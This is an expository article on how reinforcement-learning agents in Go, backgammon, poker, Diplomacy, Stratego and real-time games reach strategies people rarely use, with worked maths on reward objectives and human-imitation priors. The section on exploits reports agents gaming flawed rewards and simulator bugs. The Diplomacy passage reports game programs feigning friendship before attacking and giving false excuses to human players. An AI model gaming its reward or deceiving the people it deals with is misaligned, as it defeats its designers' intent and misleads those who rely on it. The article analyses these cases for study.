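# Non-human problem-solving strategies in agents trained in games, simulations and robots

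## What a non-human strategy is and how reward-driven learning can reach one

Reinforcement learning is a way of training computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a numerical score, and the training procedure adjusts the program so that actions followed by high scores become more likely. The modern field took shape in the late 1980s from older work on animal learning and the control of machines. Since then, programs trained this way have beaten leading professionals at Go and several video games, and engineers have used them to control the plasma in fusion reactors.

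A non-human strategy is an effective way of doing a task that people rarely or never use. Some trained programs solve their task in a way that people had not used, had rejected, or could not carry out. The best-known example is Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Calling a strategy non-human requires evidence both that it works and that people doing the same task seldom use it.

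### A game that starts with a loss

A small game in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates most of the basic ideas. A player makes ten moves between 12 positions joined by 30 links, seeing only the links that lead out of the current position. Each link adds or subtracts points, from −50 to +400. Links worth 200 points are easy to reach, and a player who takes only these finishes with at most 2,000. Every route from the low-value region to the 400-point links includes at least three links that subtract points. A player who loses 50 points three times and then gains 400 seven times finishes with 2,650.

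The *agent* is the program that plays. It observes a situation (the links on offer) and chooses an action (one of those links). Its *policy* is the rule that gives each action a probability, usually a neural network (a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers). The *reward* is the points on the link. A *simulator* is a program that works out what each action leads to. Here it lays out the network, moves the player and reports the points. It runs fast enough for an agent to play thousands of games while a person plays a few.

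Brinkmann and colleagues trained their agent by Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which the network estimates a value, written Q, for each available action. Q is the total number of points that the action and everything after it will bring. At first the agent moves at random. After each move, training shifts the estimate for the link just taken towards the points received plus the highest estimate at the next stop. Once the agent has found a 400-point link by chance, the estimate for the link before it rises, then the one before that, until a −50 link at the start has a higher estimate than the 200-point link beside it. The agents settled on the greedy route first and switched to the loss-first route later. Training took 20,000 games and about five minutes. Of 600 people who played in groups without machines, one discovered the loss-first route.

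There are other ways to build a player for the same game. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to copy recorded human actions, and training on the records of those 600 people would have produced a greedy player. *Search* means looking ahead through possible continuations before choosing. The agent in the network game didn't search, but reacted to the links in front of it. Chess and Go programs usually combine a trained network with search. In *self-play*, which applies to games with more than one player, the agent plays copies or earlier versions of itself, so its opponents improve as it does and training can do without human games.

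### The objective

What training tries to maximise is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

J(π) = E[ r₁ + γ·r₂ + γ²·r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy, r₁ is the reward after the first action, r₂ the reward after the second, and so on. E is the average over all the games the policy might produce, including the effects of chance. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that arrive later. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) notes that a γ close to 0 gives short-sighted behaviour. In the network game, changing γ can reverse which route is worth more. At γ = 0.99, the value Brinkmann and colleagues used, the ideal loss-first route is worth about 2,488 and the ideal greedy route about 1,912. At γ = 0.5, the loss-first route is worth about 12 and the greedy route about 400, so an agent with that setting should learn to play like most of the people did.

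The training objective, expected return, makes no reference to people. Two policies with the same expected return count as equally good, even if only one resembles how a human champion plays. The objective also doesn't push agents away from human behaviour, so when the human strategy is the best one, successful training leads to it. An agent departs from that strategy when training happens to find one that scores higher, or when training stalls at an odd strategy that is only good enough.

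### The objective with a human prior

Designers can put the missing term in. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, first trained a policy to imitate human players, then charged the agent for straying from it. For a single decision the agent maximises

Σ π(a)·Q(a) − λ·KL(π ‖ π_human)

The sum runs over the available actions a. π(a) is the probability that the agent chooses a, Q(a) is the expected value of choosing it, and π_human(a) is the probability that people choose it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ π(a)·log[π(a)/π_human(a)], which is zero when the two policies match and grows as the agent gives more probability to actions that people seldom take. λ (lambda) is the penalty for each unit of divergence. As λ decreases, the reward has more influence on the policy, and the agent can move further from human play.

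This problem has an exact solution:

π(a) ∝ π_human(a)·exp(Q(a)/λ)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side for each action by its total over all actions, called Z, makes the probabilities add up to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the formula with basic calculus. Setting the slope of the objective with respect to each π(a) to zero, under the condition that the probabilities sum to one, gives log π(a) = log π_human(a) + Q(a)/λ + a constant, and taking exponentials gives the formula. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it without calculus. The score of any policy equals λ·log Z minus λ times its divergence from the policy in the formula. Divergence is never negative, so no other policy can score higher. Control theorists had the same exponential form by 2007,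 and Dymetman counts several fields that have rediscovered it since. In a game of many moves, every situation has its own Q values and its own Z, and λ·log Z becomes the value of being in that situation, as in the version in *A Subgoal-driven RL Framework for Improving Long-Horizon Web Agents* (2026).

Suppose a position has two possible moves, A and B. People play B once in 10,000 times and A otherwise, but B is worth 0.1 more, which could mean that it wins ten percentage points more often. The formula multiplies the human ratio of B to A, 1 to 9,999, by exp(0.1/λ).

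| λ | Multiplier exp(0.1/λ) | Agent's probability of playing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.4 | 0.07% |
| 0.02 | 148 | 1.5% |
| 0.01 | 22,026 | 69% |
| 0.005 | 485 million | over 99.99% |

Halving λ from 0.02 to 0.01 abruptly turns B from a rare move into the agent's usual one. An agent that always played B would have a divergence of log(10,000), or about 9.2. At λ = 0.01 that gives a penalty of 0.092, slightly less than the gain of 0.1, so always playing B has a net benefit of about 0.008. The 69–31 mixture does slightly better, with a net benefit of about 0.012. At λ = 0.05 the penalty for always playing B rises to 0.46, while the gain is still 0.1.

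The advantage a move needs grows only with the logarithm of its rarity. If people played B once in 100,000 times, the advantage it needs to be equally attractive at λ = 0.01 would rise by just 0.023. A weak human prior therefore does little to prevent very rare moves. Only a probability of exactly zero rules out a move completely, and imitation networks seldom assign one. In practice, Q is also an estimate, so overestimating B's value by 0.1 has the same effect on the agent as a real advantage of 0.1.

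A penalty for departing from human play that stays in force can limit drift in a way that a human starting point alone does not. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, studied a seven-player board game of alliances, in the variant where players cannot talk. Self-play that only started from a human-imitation policy still drifted to ways of playing that did not fit with people's. The penalty let the researchers choose how much drift to allow by adjusting its weight, λ, which they set high for the agent's model of the other players and lower for the agent itself. The agent therefore expected roughly human moves from the others but was freer in its own.

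Departing from the imitation policy can even make an agent's play more human-like. Jacob and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, a look-ahead method that grows a tree of continuations and favours moves with a high estimated value or a high prior probability. When the prior comes from a policy that imitates humans, the search approximately penalises departures from human play. Adding the search raised the share of moves the program predicted correctly from 53.2% to 54.3% for chess players rated around 1900, and from 57.8% to 58.5% for professional Go players. With some settings, the program also beat the plain imitator in more than 90% of games. The gains in prediction are small, but they make sense because strong players also look ahead, and pure copying misses part of what they do.

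### Four kinds of strategy under one name

Agents find some strategies that people had simply missed or dismissed. The loss-first route is one example. In another, the poker program Libratus bet many times the size of the pot. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts from researchers, reports that top players had long ignored such bets because bad players made them. Strategies of this kind are better by the standard people were already using, and someone who copies one well should gain.

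An exploit earns its reward through a flaw in the score, the rules or the simulator. Dharna and colleagues classify exploits by where the flaw is. A household robot rewarded for "less visible clutter" may push things under the table. The score is wrong in this case, and the fix is to change the reward. In other cases the score is sensible but the environment has a bug, as when agents in a simulated game of hide-and-seek used errors in its physics, and the fix is to repair the environment. Dharna and colleagues concede that the boundary between the two kinds is fuzzy, because rewards and constraints define a task jointly. The boundary between exploits and better solutions is harder to draw than they suggest, because both score well and the training procedure treats them identically. Only the designer's intention separates them, and by assumption the reward has failed to capture it.

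Other solutions need a non-human body or non-human speed, so a person may understand them perfectly and still be unable to use them. A robot arm whose wrist turns full circle can unscrew a lid in one motion, and a program that issues commands every few milliseconds can use timings that no hand could match. Solutions that rely on a machine's greater capacity for calculation also belong in this group. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) distinguish the raw computing power of machines from new knowledge and new ways of reasoning over old knowledge, and they are interested in teaching only the last two.

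A non-human strategy can also be an arbitrary convention, which need not be better than what people do. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle converge on a policy that does not lose on average to any opponent, however unfamiliar the opponent's habits. There is no such guarantee when agents must cooperate, because a convention that works with one partner can be useless or dangerous with another. Bakhtin and colleagues note that there may be any number of workable conventions, of which people use a few. For example, agents that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not arrive at English. Jacob and colleagues give the case of a self-driving car at a four-way stop, which has to follow the local custom however well its own solution works among copies of itself.

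### Surprising and unlike people

Reports of non-human strategies often rely on experts' surprise, which is evidence of what the experts expected. Whether a strategy is unlike human behaviour depends on how often people use it. Experts can be surprised by a strategy that people often use, or expect one that people rarely use.

Dharna and colleagues recount an experiment with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or betray each other. Agents that took account of their opponent's learning arrived at tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating first and betraying only in response to betrayal. This surprised the researchers, though theorists had described the strategy decades earlier. Brinkmann and colleagues, by contrast, were not surprised by the loss-first route. They had designed their game around it and expected the machine to find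 it within minutes, yet human players almost never took it.

How rare a strategy is among humans depends on which humans are counted. Professional poker players rarely made the oversized bets that Libratus used, but weak players made them fairly often, for no good reason. Libratus's bets therefore look alien compared with professional play, but they resemble weak players' recklessness until someone checks which hands it made them with. A collection of anecdotes cannot show how common non-human strategies are, because the anecdotes were chosen for being unexpected.

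### Where the difference could come from

Researchers have proposed several causes, and the network game is useful for telling them apart because it holds some of them still.

The most obvious difference between people and trained agents is the objective. People playing a game want points, but they also want to avoid looking foolish, finish soon, or stay within what others find acceptable. Brinkmann and colleagues note that people may leave some strategies unexplored for good reasons, including ethical ones. These concerns don't affect what an agent learns unless someone builds them into its reward or prior.

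Machines may also have found the better strategy because they had more experience. In the five-minute learning phase, people got through six networks and the machines through 1,000. Brinkmann and colleagues ran a simulation in which human-like players had ten tries and a 1% chance per try of attempting the better strategy, an average of 0.1 attempts. Machine-like players had at least 1,000 tries and up to a 50% chance, or 500 attempts. More tries and less bias each made discovery more likely. Because the researchers chose those numbers, the simulation shows that the two causes could be enough, but not how much each contributed among real people. The real players do seem to have been biased as well as short of time. They took routes with three losses less often than random movement would have, and those with more opportunity to learn showed no clear sign of losing the habit.

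Machines do not necessarily explore more widely than people. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) compared college students with agents built on large language models as both learned unfamiliar games, and the students varied their play more. The similarity between one sequence of actions and the next averaged 0.54 for people and 0.66 for agents. After a poor round, people set a new personal best in the next round 33% of the time, compared with 22% for agents. The best human player also reached higher top scores than any model in the comparison. The Q-learning agent explored broadly because its training procedure forced it to make random moves over thousands of consecutive games.

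Differences in body and senses matter for robots and fast video games, but they cannot explain the network result. The agent received the same information as the people, namely the links leading out of the current point, and it also made ten moves.

Dharna and colleagues favour attitude to risk as the explanation for several of their game-playing cases. Under the standard objective, only the average score matters. A plan that brings 11 points half the time and nothing otherwise therefore beats a certain 5, and an agent trained long enough will choose it every time, while people often give extra weight to the worst outcome. The evidence is mostly testimony. For example, one expert suspects that copying the all-in opening of the Diplomacy program Diplodocus would raise his average, but he still won't play it. Such testimony fits the explanation well, but it is hard for an observer to distinguish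 reluctance to take a risk from never having learned that the risk improves the average result.

The remaining explanation is the lack of a teaching tradition. People learn chess or Go from teachers and books, and they pick up a sense of which ideas belong in which positions along with the moves. Schut and colleagues studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely by self-play, and conjecture that its play differs because it never acquired those prior biases. This is plausible and would account for strategies that people had seen and rejected, but people can also miss a strategy without a tradition. The first 195 players of the network game had no earlier players to learn from, and none of them found the loss-first route. In Go, people have had centuries of teaching and the machine has played millions of games, so a match between them can't show which made the difference.

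## What matches against expert players show

Most of the famous examples of non-human strategies come from matches. Playing a strong opponent is a demanding test of whether a strategy works, and experts watching can point out moves that break with normal practice. People who later copy a strategy test it further, because they have to use it without the machine's speed or memory.

### Backgammon openings in the 1990s

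Backgammon is a race between two players who move checkers around a track of numbered points according to dice rolls. A checker alone on a point is exposed: an opponent who lands there sends it back to the start. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, described a neural network that learned the game by self-play. For any position, it estimated each side's chances of an ordinary win and of a double win. It chose the move that led to the position with the best estimate. After every move, training changed the network's adjustable numbers, w, by

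Δw = α·(Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ)·Σ λ^(t−k)·∇Yₖ

Yₜ is the estimate at move t, so the bracket is the change in the estimate from move t to the next move. ∇Yₖ is the direction in which to change w to raise the estimate for move k, and the sum runs over all the moves so far. λ, which is unrelated here to the penalty for leaving human play, controls how far back the correction reaches, and α sets its size. At the end of the game, the real result replaces the next estimate.

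The program learned no moves from human games, but the versions that played champions used human knowledge. Besides the positions of the checkers, they received hand-designed measurements, such as the strength of a blockade. A version given only the positions reached the level of Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games.

TD-Gammon's best-known departure from expert play was in its opening move. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by using the 1 to move a checker from the 6 point to the 5 point. This play, called slotting, risks a hit in return for the chance to build a strong position quickly. TD-Gammon instead split its two rearmost checkers, moving one from the 24 point to the 23 point.

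Bill Robertie, a former world champion, published an article in 1992 that included a rollout of the two plays. In a rollout, a computer plays each candidate position to the end thousands of times with different dice and compares the average results. Splitting had the better average. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments, and by 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from competition, though it later partly returned for the 2-1 roll.

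TD-Gammon had played both sides of that rollout, so if it handled the positions after a slot badly, slotting would have looked worse than it was. Tesauro answered that even intermediate-strength programs had given trustworthy rollouts in most ordinary positions. The tournament results are a more independent check, but they are weak evidence about one opening move because they consist of a few successes by players who were already among the best.

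TD-Gammon disagreed more strikingly with experts over a position from the 1988 World Cup of Backgammon. Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled 4-4, hit an enemy checker and used the rest of the roll to build a blocking point. Three world-class commentators approved. TD-Gammon made the same hit but moved its two back checkers up to the 17 point, which players regarded as a poorer defensive position than the point the checkers had left. In a long rollout, TD-Gammon's choice came out ahead by nearly a tenth of a point per game.

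That margin is no larger than the network's usual error in estimating a single position, but the comparison uses rollouts, which are based on the results of finished games. Tesauro also argued that the network misjudges similar positions in the same direction, so most of the error cancels when it ranks them. Most experts accepted the conclusion and began to value the 17 point more highly.

TD-Gammon did all this without winning a series. It lost by 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991, by 7 over 38 games in 1992, and by 1 over 40 games against Robertie. A match score reflects every decision, including those in endgames and on doubling the stakes, where the program was weaker. Kit Woolsey, one of the world's top ten players, used rollouts to check the difficult decisions in dozens of its games. He concluded that it judged complicated positions better than he did, but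 that he was still better in some technical endings. A program can therefore lose overall while having a better strategy in one part of the game, and it must also be possible to win overall with a worse strategy in one part.

Tesauro thought the dice had helped the program discover strategies because they forced it into varied positions. In a game without chance, self-play can settle into a narrow set of positions and a bad strategy that happens to work there.

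### Move 37 and the corners of the Go board

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, trying to surround more of the board than their opponent. Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in March 2016 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an enemy stone to press it towards the edge. Teachers tell players to do this on the third or fourth line from the edge, but AlphaGo did it on the fifth. David Silver, who led the project at the AI company DeepMind, recalled in an interview reprinted by Dharna and colleagues that Go players suspected the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. His colleague Marc Lanctot, watching in London, remembers spending an hour or two trying to work out the plan.

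After the match, Google, DeepMind's parent company, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The figure comes from a network trained to predict human moves on strong players' games from an internet server. It is an estimate for those players, and such a network has little data for distinguishing a chance of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in 1,000.

Google gave the same figure, 1 in 10,000, for Move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played and which led to his only win. Individually improbable moves are quite common in Go. A position early in the game offers more than 200 legal moves. If 200 of them each had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a person would play one of them about 2% of the time. Most would be blunders. Move 37 stood out because it was both rare and good, and the estimate measures only its rarity.

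The evidence that the move was good came later. According to AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), KataGo, a strong Go program released after the match, would have exchanged one pair of moves elsewhere first and then played the same move. This is better evidence than the result of the game. Silver said the move ended up winning it, but the game went on for another 174 moves, and An Younggil, a professional who reviewed it, thought control changed hands several times. KataGo's assessment isn't fully independent, since it also learned by self-play and may share some of AlphaGo's tendencies.

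Other moves in the match looked odd because AlphaGo maximised its chance of winning regardless of the margin, a slightly different goal from the one commentators had in mind. It would choose a line that won by a point and a half with 99% probability over one that won by 20 points with 80%. Commentators called its Move 167 in the same game a blatant mistake. A player with a safe lead can give up some points and still win, so a move that wastes points need not be an error or a new idea.

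Professionals changed how they played. In comments collected by Google DeepMind (2017), the world champion Zhou Ruiyang said that everyone was now trying styles nobody had tried before, and that no move seemed impossible any more. Lee recalled in *8 years later* (2024) that players around the world had used AlphaGo to look for new moves and strategies. This change is broader than the adoption of one shoulder hit and harder to trace to any particular game. DeepMind and Google published both sets of comments, so they are not a random sample of professional opinion. Statistical studies of professional games are a better measure of the change.

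AlphaGo first learned from human games, so it is unclear how much of its play came from them. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, started from random moves and learned only by self-play. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, records what it played as training went on. In each position, AlphaGo Zero ran a tree search of 1,600 simulated continuations. Training then moved the network's choices closer to the moves the search favoured, and its evaluations closer to the game's final result.

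After three hours of training, AlphaGo Zero chased captures much as a human beginner does. By 19 hours its games involved territory, influence and the survival of groups of stones. It also arrived at joseki, the standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries. Silver and colleagues illustrated five of these and gave the hour each first appeared. At 10 hours the program most often played a weak sequence. At 47 hours it favored a corner invasion that is also common among professionals, which it later replaced with a variation people hadn't known. In the interview, Silver went beyond the published examples, saying that the system had found all the joseki humans played before it discarded some, and that top players now study the replacements.

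AlphaGo Zero often played at least some of the human joseki, then moved away from them while its results against earlier versions were still improving. Its departures therefore look more like choices between alternatives it had already tried than a result of never having encountered the human sequences. They don't prove that each abandoned joseki is inferior, because the program improved in many ways at once. AlphaGo Zero also gives some support to human tradition, because it reproduced part of that tradition without access to human games.

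AlphaGo Zero was late to learn about ladders, which human beginners learn early. In a ladder, one player repeatedly threatens to capture a stone, the other extends it by one each time, and the chain zigzags across the board. The chain escapes if it reaches a friendly stone, perhaps 15 lines away. A person can learn this as a rule and follow the diagonal by eye. The program had no such rule, so its search had to follow a long series of forced moves, or its network had to learn from many examples that a distant stone changes the result. Later programs trained in the same way also learned ladders slowly. An agent can therefore reach a high level while lacking knowledge that any human player of that level would have.

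The finished program won 100–0 against the earlier version that had beaten Lee. A larger network trained for 40 days won 89–11 against another earlier version, which had used human data and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. The program also matched human moves less often than a network trained on human games did, which is more systematic evidence of a difference from human play than any single corner sequence.

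### Bets and alliances

In poker, each player has to act without knowing the other's cards, so a good strategy must also conceal information. Libratus beat four professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017, over 120,000 hands. Dharna and colleagues mistakenly call it a neural-network-based agent. It computed its strategy with an algorithm that repeatedly plays against itself and shifts probability towards choices that would have done better, and stored the results in tables. Libratus is relevant here because it learned from self-play and reward without copying human hands, but it is not evidence about neural networks.

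Noam Brown, who built Libratus with Tuomas Sandholm, said people usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot, or up to one and a half times the pot if they are adventurous. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100 or $200. Such a bet is hard to answer with a very good hand, because the hand loses only to the best possible one and the bet may be a bluff. Brown watched professionals take five minutes over such decisions.

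The professionals lost even though the researchers gave them, after each day's play, a record of every hand the program had held, including hands that players normally never see. This is a strong check on whether the program won by confusing its opponents, because such a strategy should have weakened as they studied it. The professionals said they would use more overbets, and Brown reports that these have since become much more popular in high-stakes games. He attributes the bet's success to using it in the right spots with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs, so the players took up more than the size of the bet.

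Diplodocus, the Diplomacy program, is a different case because its training continually penalized departures from human play. In Diplomacy, players control European powers before the First World War, and in the version of the game used here, they can signal to one another only through their moves. Bakhtin and colleagues entered two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players. Both had a higher average score than every person who played more than two games.

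The expert Markus Zijlstra, whose account Dharna and colleagues reproduce, says that Diplodocus played Germany as a naval power in the early game. Experienced players build armies as Germany, because fleets are little use for defending it and its western border with France is weak. Diplodocus sent the fleets to attack Scandinavia and left the border thinly guarded. According to Zijlstra, French players usually had a chance to attack but didn't, because they saw no threat in a Germany with fleets.

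The tournament results call for caution because, on this explanation, the naval opening did well against people who had not learned to punish it. If French players started attacking, its results might fall, and the traditional army-based opening could prove better. In poker, the professionals tested Libratus in this way to some extent by studying each night. Zijlstra's account describes no similar test of Germany's fleets.

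In another game Diplodocus, playing England, abandoned its entire homeland. Players normally defend their home centres first, because a power that holds none of them cannot build new units. Diplodocus moved its forces to areas easier to hold, later retook its homeland and finished in a very strong position. Zijlstra now moves towards Scandinavia and the Iberian peninsula more readily when under attack, and says this helped him keep pace with the program for much of one tournament. He also adopted a milder version of its alliances.

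Diplodocus was effective partly because it behaved like a human player. As Italy, it entered territory belonging to Zijlstra's Austria, which players usually take as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported Austrian units when this had no tactical use, a recognised way to signal friendship. Zijlstra began to cooperate, left himself slightly exposed and suffered a crippling attack. A related program, Cicero, which negotiated in English, often stopped replying to players it was about to disappoint and later apologised for not having seen their message in time. The excuse probably came from human games in its training data. Both programs relied on signals that people already understood, and a policy without a human prior might never have found them.

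### Stratego and Generals.io

Stratego has much more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's rank only when that piece fights. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 possible starting hands in Texas hold'em. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2026) trained an agent called Ataraxos on 163 million games of self-play and no human games. One network arranges the pieces and another moves them. A third predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, so that the agent can search by playing out each candidate move under many plausible arrangements.

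Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. If the 16 decisive games had been independent and evenly matched, Ataraxos would have won at least 15 of them with probability 17/65,536, or about 0.026%. Sokota and colleagues point out that the games were not independent, because Niemeijer could adapt from one to the next. That should have helped him. The researchers had told him the program's strategy would stay fixed, spread the games over three weeks and paid him extra for wins and draws. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games.

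Players noticed that Ataraxos sets up its pieces differently from people. It more often puts valuable pieces near the front and hides its Flag, the piece whose capture loses the game, in a back corner that people consider hard to defend. During play, it keeps its Scouts, weak pieces that can cross the board in one move, until much later than people do. It uses some common bluffs sparingly and makes others that people consider far too risky.

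Some differences concern manners more than skill. When losing, Ataraxos stalls and harasses its opponent in ways that some players find rude. It also makes gambles that people consider arrogant because they seem to show no respect for the opponent. Its reward did not include courtesy, so it had no social reason to avoid these tactics. A person could use most of them without special ability, which suggests that players may have avoided them for reasons other than their effect on the score.

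These descriptions come from players' observations. Sokota and colleagues calculated how often Ataraxos puts each kind of piece on each square, and found that it surrounds its Flag with Bombs about two-thirds of the time. They did not give the same frequencies for top players, so the size of the difference is unknown. Players also said that Ataraxos seemed unnaturally lucky, always having the right piece in the right place. A program that estimates hidden pieces well and chooses flexible positions would give that impression, but so would any opponent who kept winning. Players have shown no sign yet of adopting its set-ups.

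One experiment with the search shows how an odd strategy can arise from a modelling error. The search normally includes a penalty for moving too far from what the trained network would do. Removing the penalty lowered the program's rating against other versions from 2,218 to 1,733, well below the 2,095 of the network playing without search. The search had modelled the opponent as playing exactly like its own network, so it found moves that worked only against that network's peculiarities and would have been unusual as well as bad.

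The evidence from Generals.io covers more matches but includes much less information about style. Generals.io is an online strategy game in which players expand across a grid, see only the area around their own territory, and try to capture an enemy base. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent trained by self-play, with a reward based only on winning or losing. The agent won 946 of 1,147 rated games in two months and came first in all ten weekly rankings. It also beat the two strongest human players, by 189 games to 67 and by 32 to 18.

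Those numbers are much stronger evidence of the agent's strength than five games of Go could be. But Straka and colleagues don't report comparing its strategies with people's. It might win with plans that no person uses, or with ordinary plans and fewer mistakes. The second possibility is serious because the game is fast. Each side may make one move every half second, so the agent gets no extra moves, but a person has very little time to count armies across a large map. The agent typically chooses a move in 32 milliseconds.

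### Speed, precision and interface

The same problem affects the three best-known agents for real-time games. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the war game StarCraft II, beat two professionals 5–0 each in December 2018. It averaged fewer commands per minute than they did, but in some battles it issued bursts of precise commands that no human could match. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera. In January 2019, a version restricted to a camera lost its only live game, against one of the same professionals. One game is weak evidence that the camera made the difference, especially since that version had also trained for less time.

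DeepMind then limited AlphaStar to 22 actions in any five seconds, gave it a camera view and entered it on the public servers, where it ranked above 99.8% of active players. Most of its strength therefore didn't depend on inhuman bursts of speed, although this result is weaker evidence of how it would do against the very best players. It first learned from recorded human games, then trained in what Straka and colleagues describe as a league, in which some agents had to find weaknesses in others. Commentators noticed that it built more workers than its bases could use efficiently, against standard advice. Any player can try that, so it is a better candidate for a strategic difference than AlphaStar's handling of individual soldiers in battle.

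OpenAI Five played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 public games. Unlike AlphaStar, it used no human demonstrations, but Straka and colleagues note that its designers gave it detailed rewards for intermediate achievements. Some of its habits could therefore reflect what the designers chose to reward. It also received exact positions and health values from the game, while people had to read them off a screen. OpenAI removed its most obvious advantage, reaction speed, by adding a delay of about a fifth of a second, but it still had the exact measurements.

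It also made choices that did not depend on reflexes. It spent gold early to revive dead heroes immediately, while professionals usually saved it for later. It also gave supporting heroes more gold and experience than teams normally did. Comparing these habits with professional practice is complicated because the matches allowed only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes. Players had developed their habits for the full game, and the best strategy may differ when most of the counters are missing.

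Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent built by Sony, is the hardest case to interpret. It lost a team competition against leading players of the driving game Gran Turismo in July 2021, by 86 points to 70, and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52. Sophy received exact information about the track and the other cars, and it could react in about 25 milliseconds, roughly a tenth of the time a trained athlete needs. Strategy and control are closely connected in racing, so if Sophy brakes later than human drivers do, lap times do not show whether drivers had missed the idea or knew about it and avoided it because a small error would put them off the track.

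Slowing the agent down, as DeepMind did with AlphaStar, shows how strong it remains at human speed. Another test is whether its strategy works when people use it. Backgammon and poker players tried this informally when they took up splitting and overbets, and the gains they reported can't be due to a machine's reflexes. Both tests are imperfect, because a slowed agent may also need retraining, and a strategy may fail for people only because they have had little practice with it.

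### Strategies that people already had

Agents often arrive at strategies that people have known for years. AlphaGo Zero found joseki that human players already used. OpenAI Five gave up the safer of its own lanes to put pressure on the enemy's, a tactic that professional teams had adopted a few years earlier. The clearest cases come from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where theorists had already worked out the strategies on paper.

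Agents that learn the game independently, each treating the other as a fixed part of the environment, usually end up betraying each other every time, because betrayal scores higher in any single round whatever the other player does. An agent trained with the learning method LOLA also models how its opponent learns and works out how its own actions will alter the opponent's next update. Cooperating with a cooperative opponent then has an additional benefit, because it makes future cooperation more likely. LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat in the experiment described earlier.

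A later method, M-FOS, learns to influence its opponents without an explicit model of how they learn. Dharna and colleagues report that it discovered extortion, a family of strategies that the theorists William Press and Freeman Dyson had described in 2012. An extortionate player sets its probabilities of cooperating so that its gains stay at a fixed multiple of its opponent's:

s₁ − P = χ·(s₂ − P)

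Here s₁ and s₂ are the two players' average scores, P is the score each gets when both betray, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor.

In the usual version of the game, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. For χ = 3, an extortioner can cooperate with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after being betrayed, 7/26 after betraying a cooperator, and never after mutual betrayal. Against someone who always cooperates, this extortioner cooperates in an average of 7 rounds out of 11 and betrays in the other 4. The extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.73 points, and the victim 21/11, or about 1.91. The extortioner therefore gains 2.73 points over the 1 point each would get if both always betrayed, three times the victim's gain of 0.91. The victim's best response is to keep cooperating, since any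 retaliation lowers both scores.

M-FOS appeared in 2022, ten years after Press and Dyson's paper. Dharna and colleagues observe that with slightly different timing, people would have recorded extortion as a machine discovery. The agent would have learned the same strategy by the same method, so whether the strategy counts as new depends on what people had published by then. Publication is also a poor guide to how people play, since theorists can describe extortion precisely while ordinary players rarely use it. Under the definition used here, a strategy can be familiar to specialists and still be non-human in practice.

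When an agent rediscovers a known strategy such as tit-for-tat or extortion, people can check its behaviour against the strategy's independently derived properties instead of relying on the agent's win rate. Such rediscoveries are also evidence against the idea that reward-driven learning naturally produces alien behaviour.

### The limits of match records

A short match gives little information even about which side is stronger. If two players are equally strong, a given player will win at least four games out of five 19% of the time. AlphaGo's 4–1 result looks decisive mainly because of its successors' results. The evidence about a specific strategy is even weaker, since a match may contain only one example of it. AlphaGo played 106 moves in its second game against Lee, and we cannot tell from the result how much Move 37 contributed.

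The opponents matter as much as the number of games. DeepNash, an earlier Stratego program from DeepMind, won 42 of 50 counted games on a website in 2022. Sokota and colleagues point out that most strong players had left the site by then. Its opponents also didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for a weakness they could exploit repeatedly. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it met. An unusual strategy is especially likely to benefit from unprepared opponents, because nobody has practised against it.

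Memorable moves also draw attention away from ordinary ones. In *From games to biology and beyond*, a look back at the ten years since the match, Hassabis (2026) credits a single creative play with demonstrating the potential of AI. Move 37 deserves attention, but people remember it because it was exceptional. Measuring how far AlphaGo departed from human play in general would require comparing all its moves, including the many that any professional would have made, with those of strong players in the same positions.

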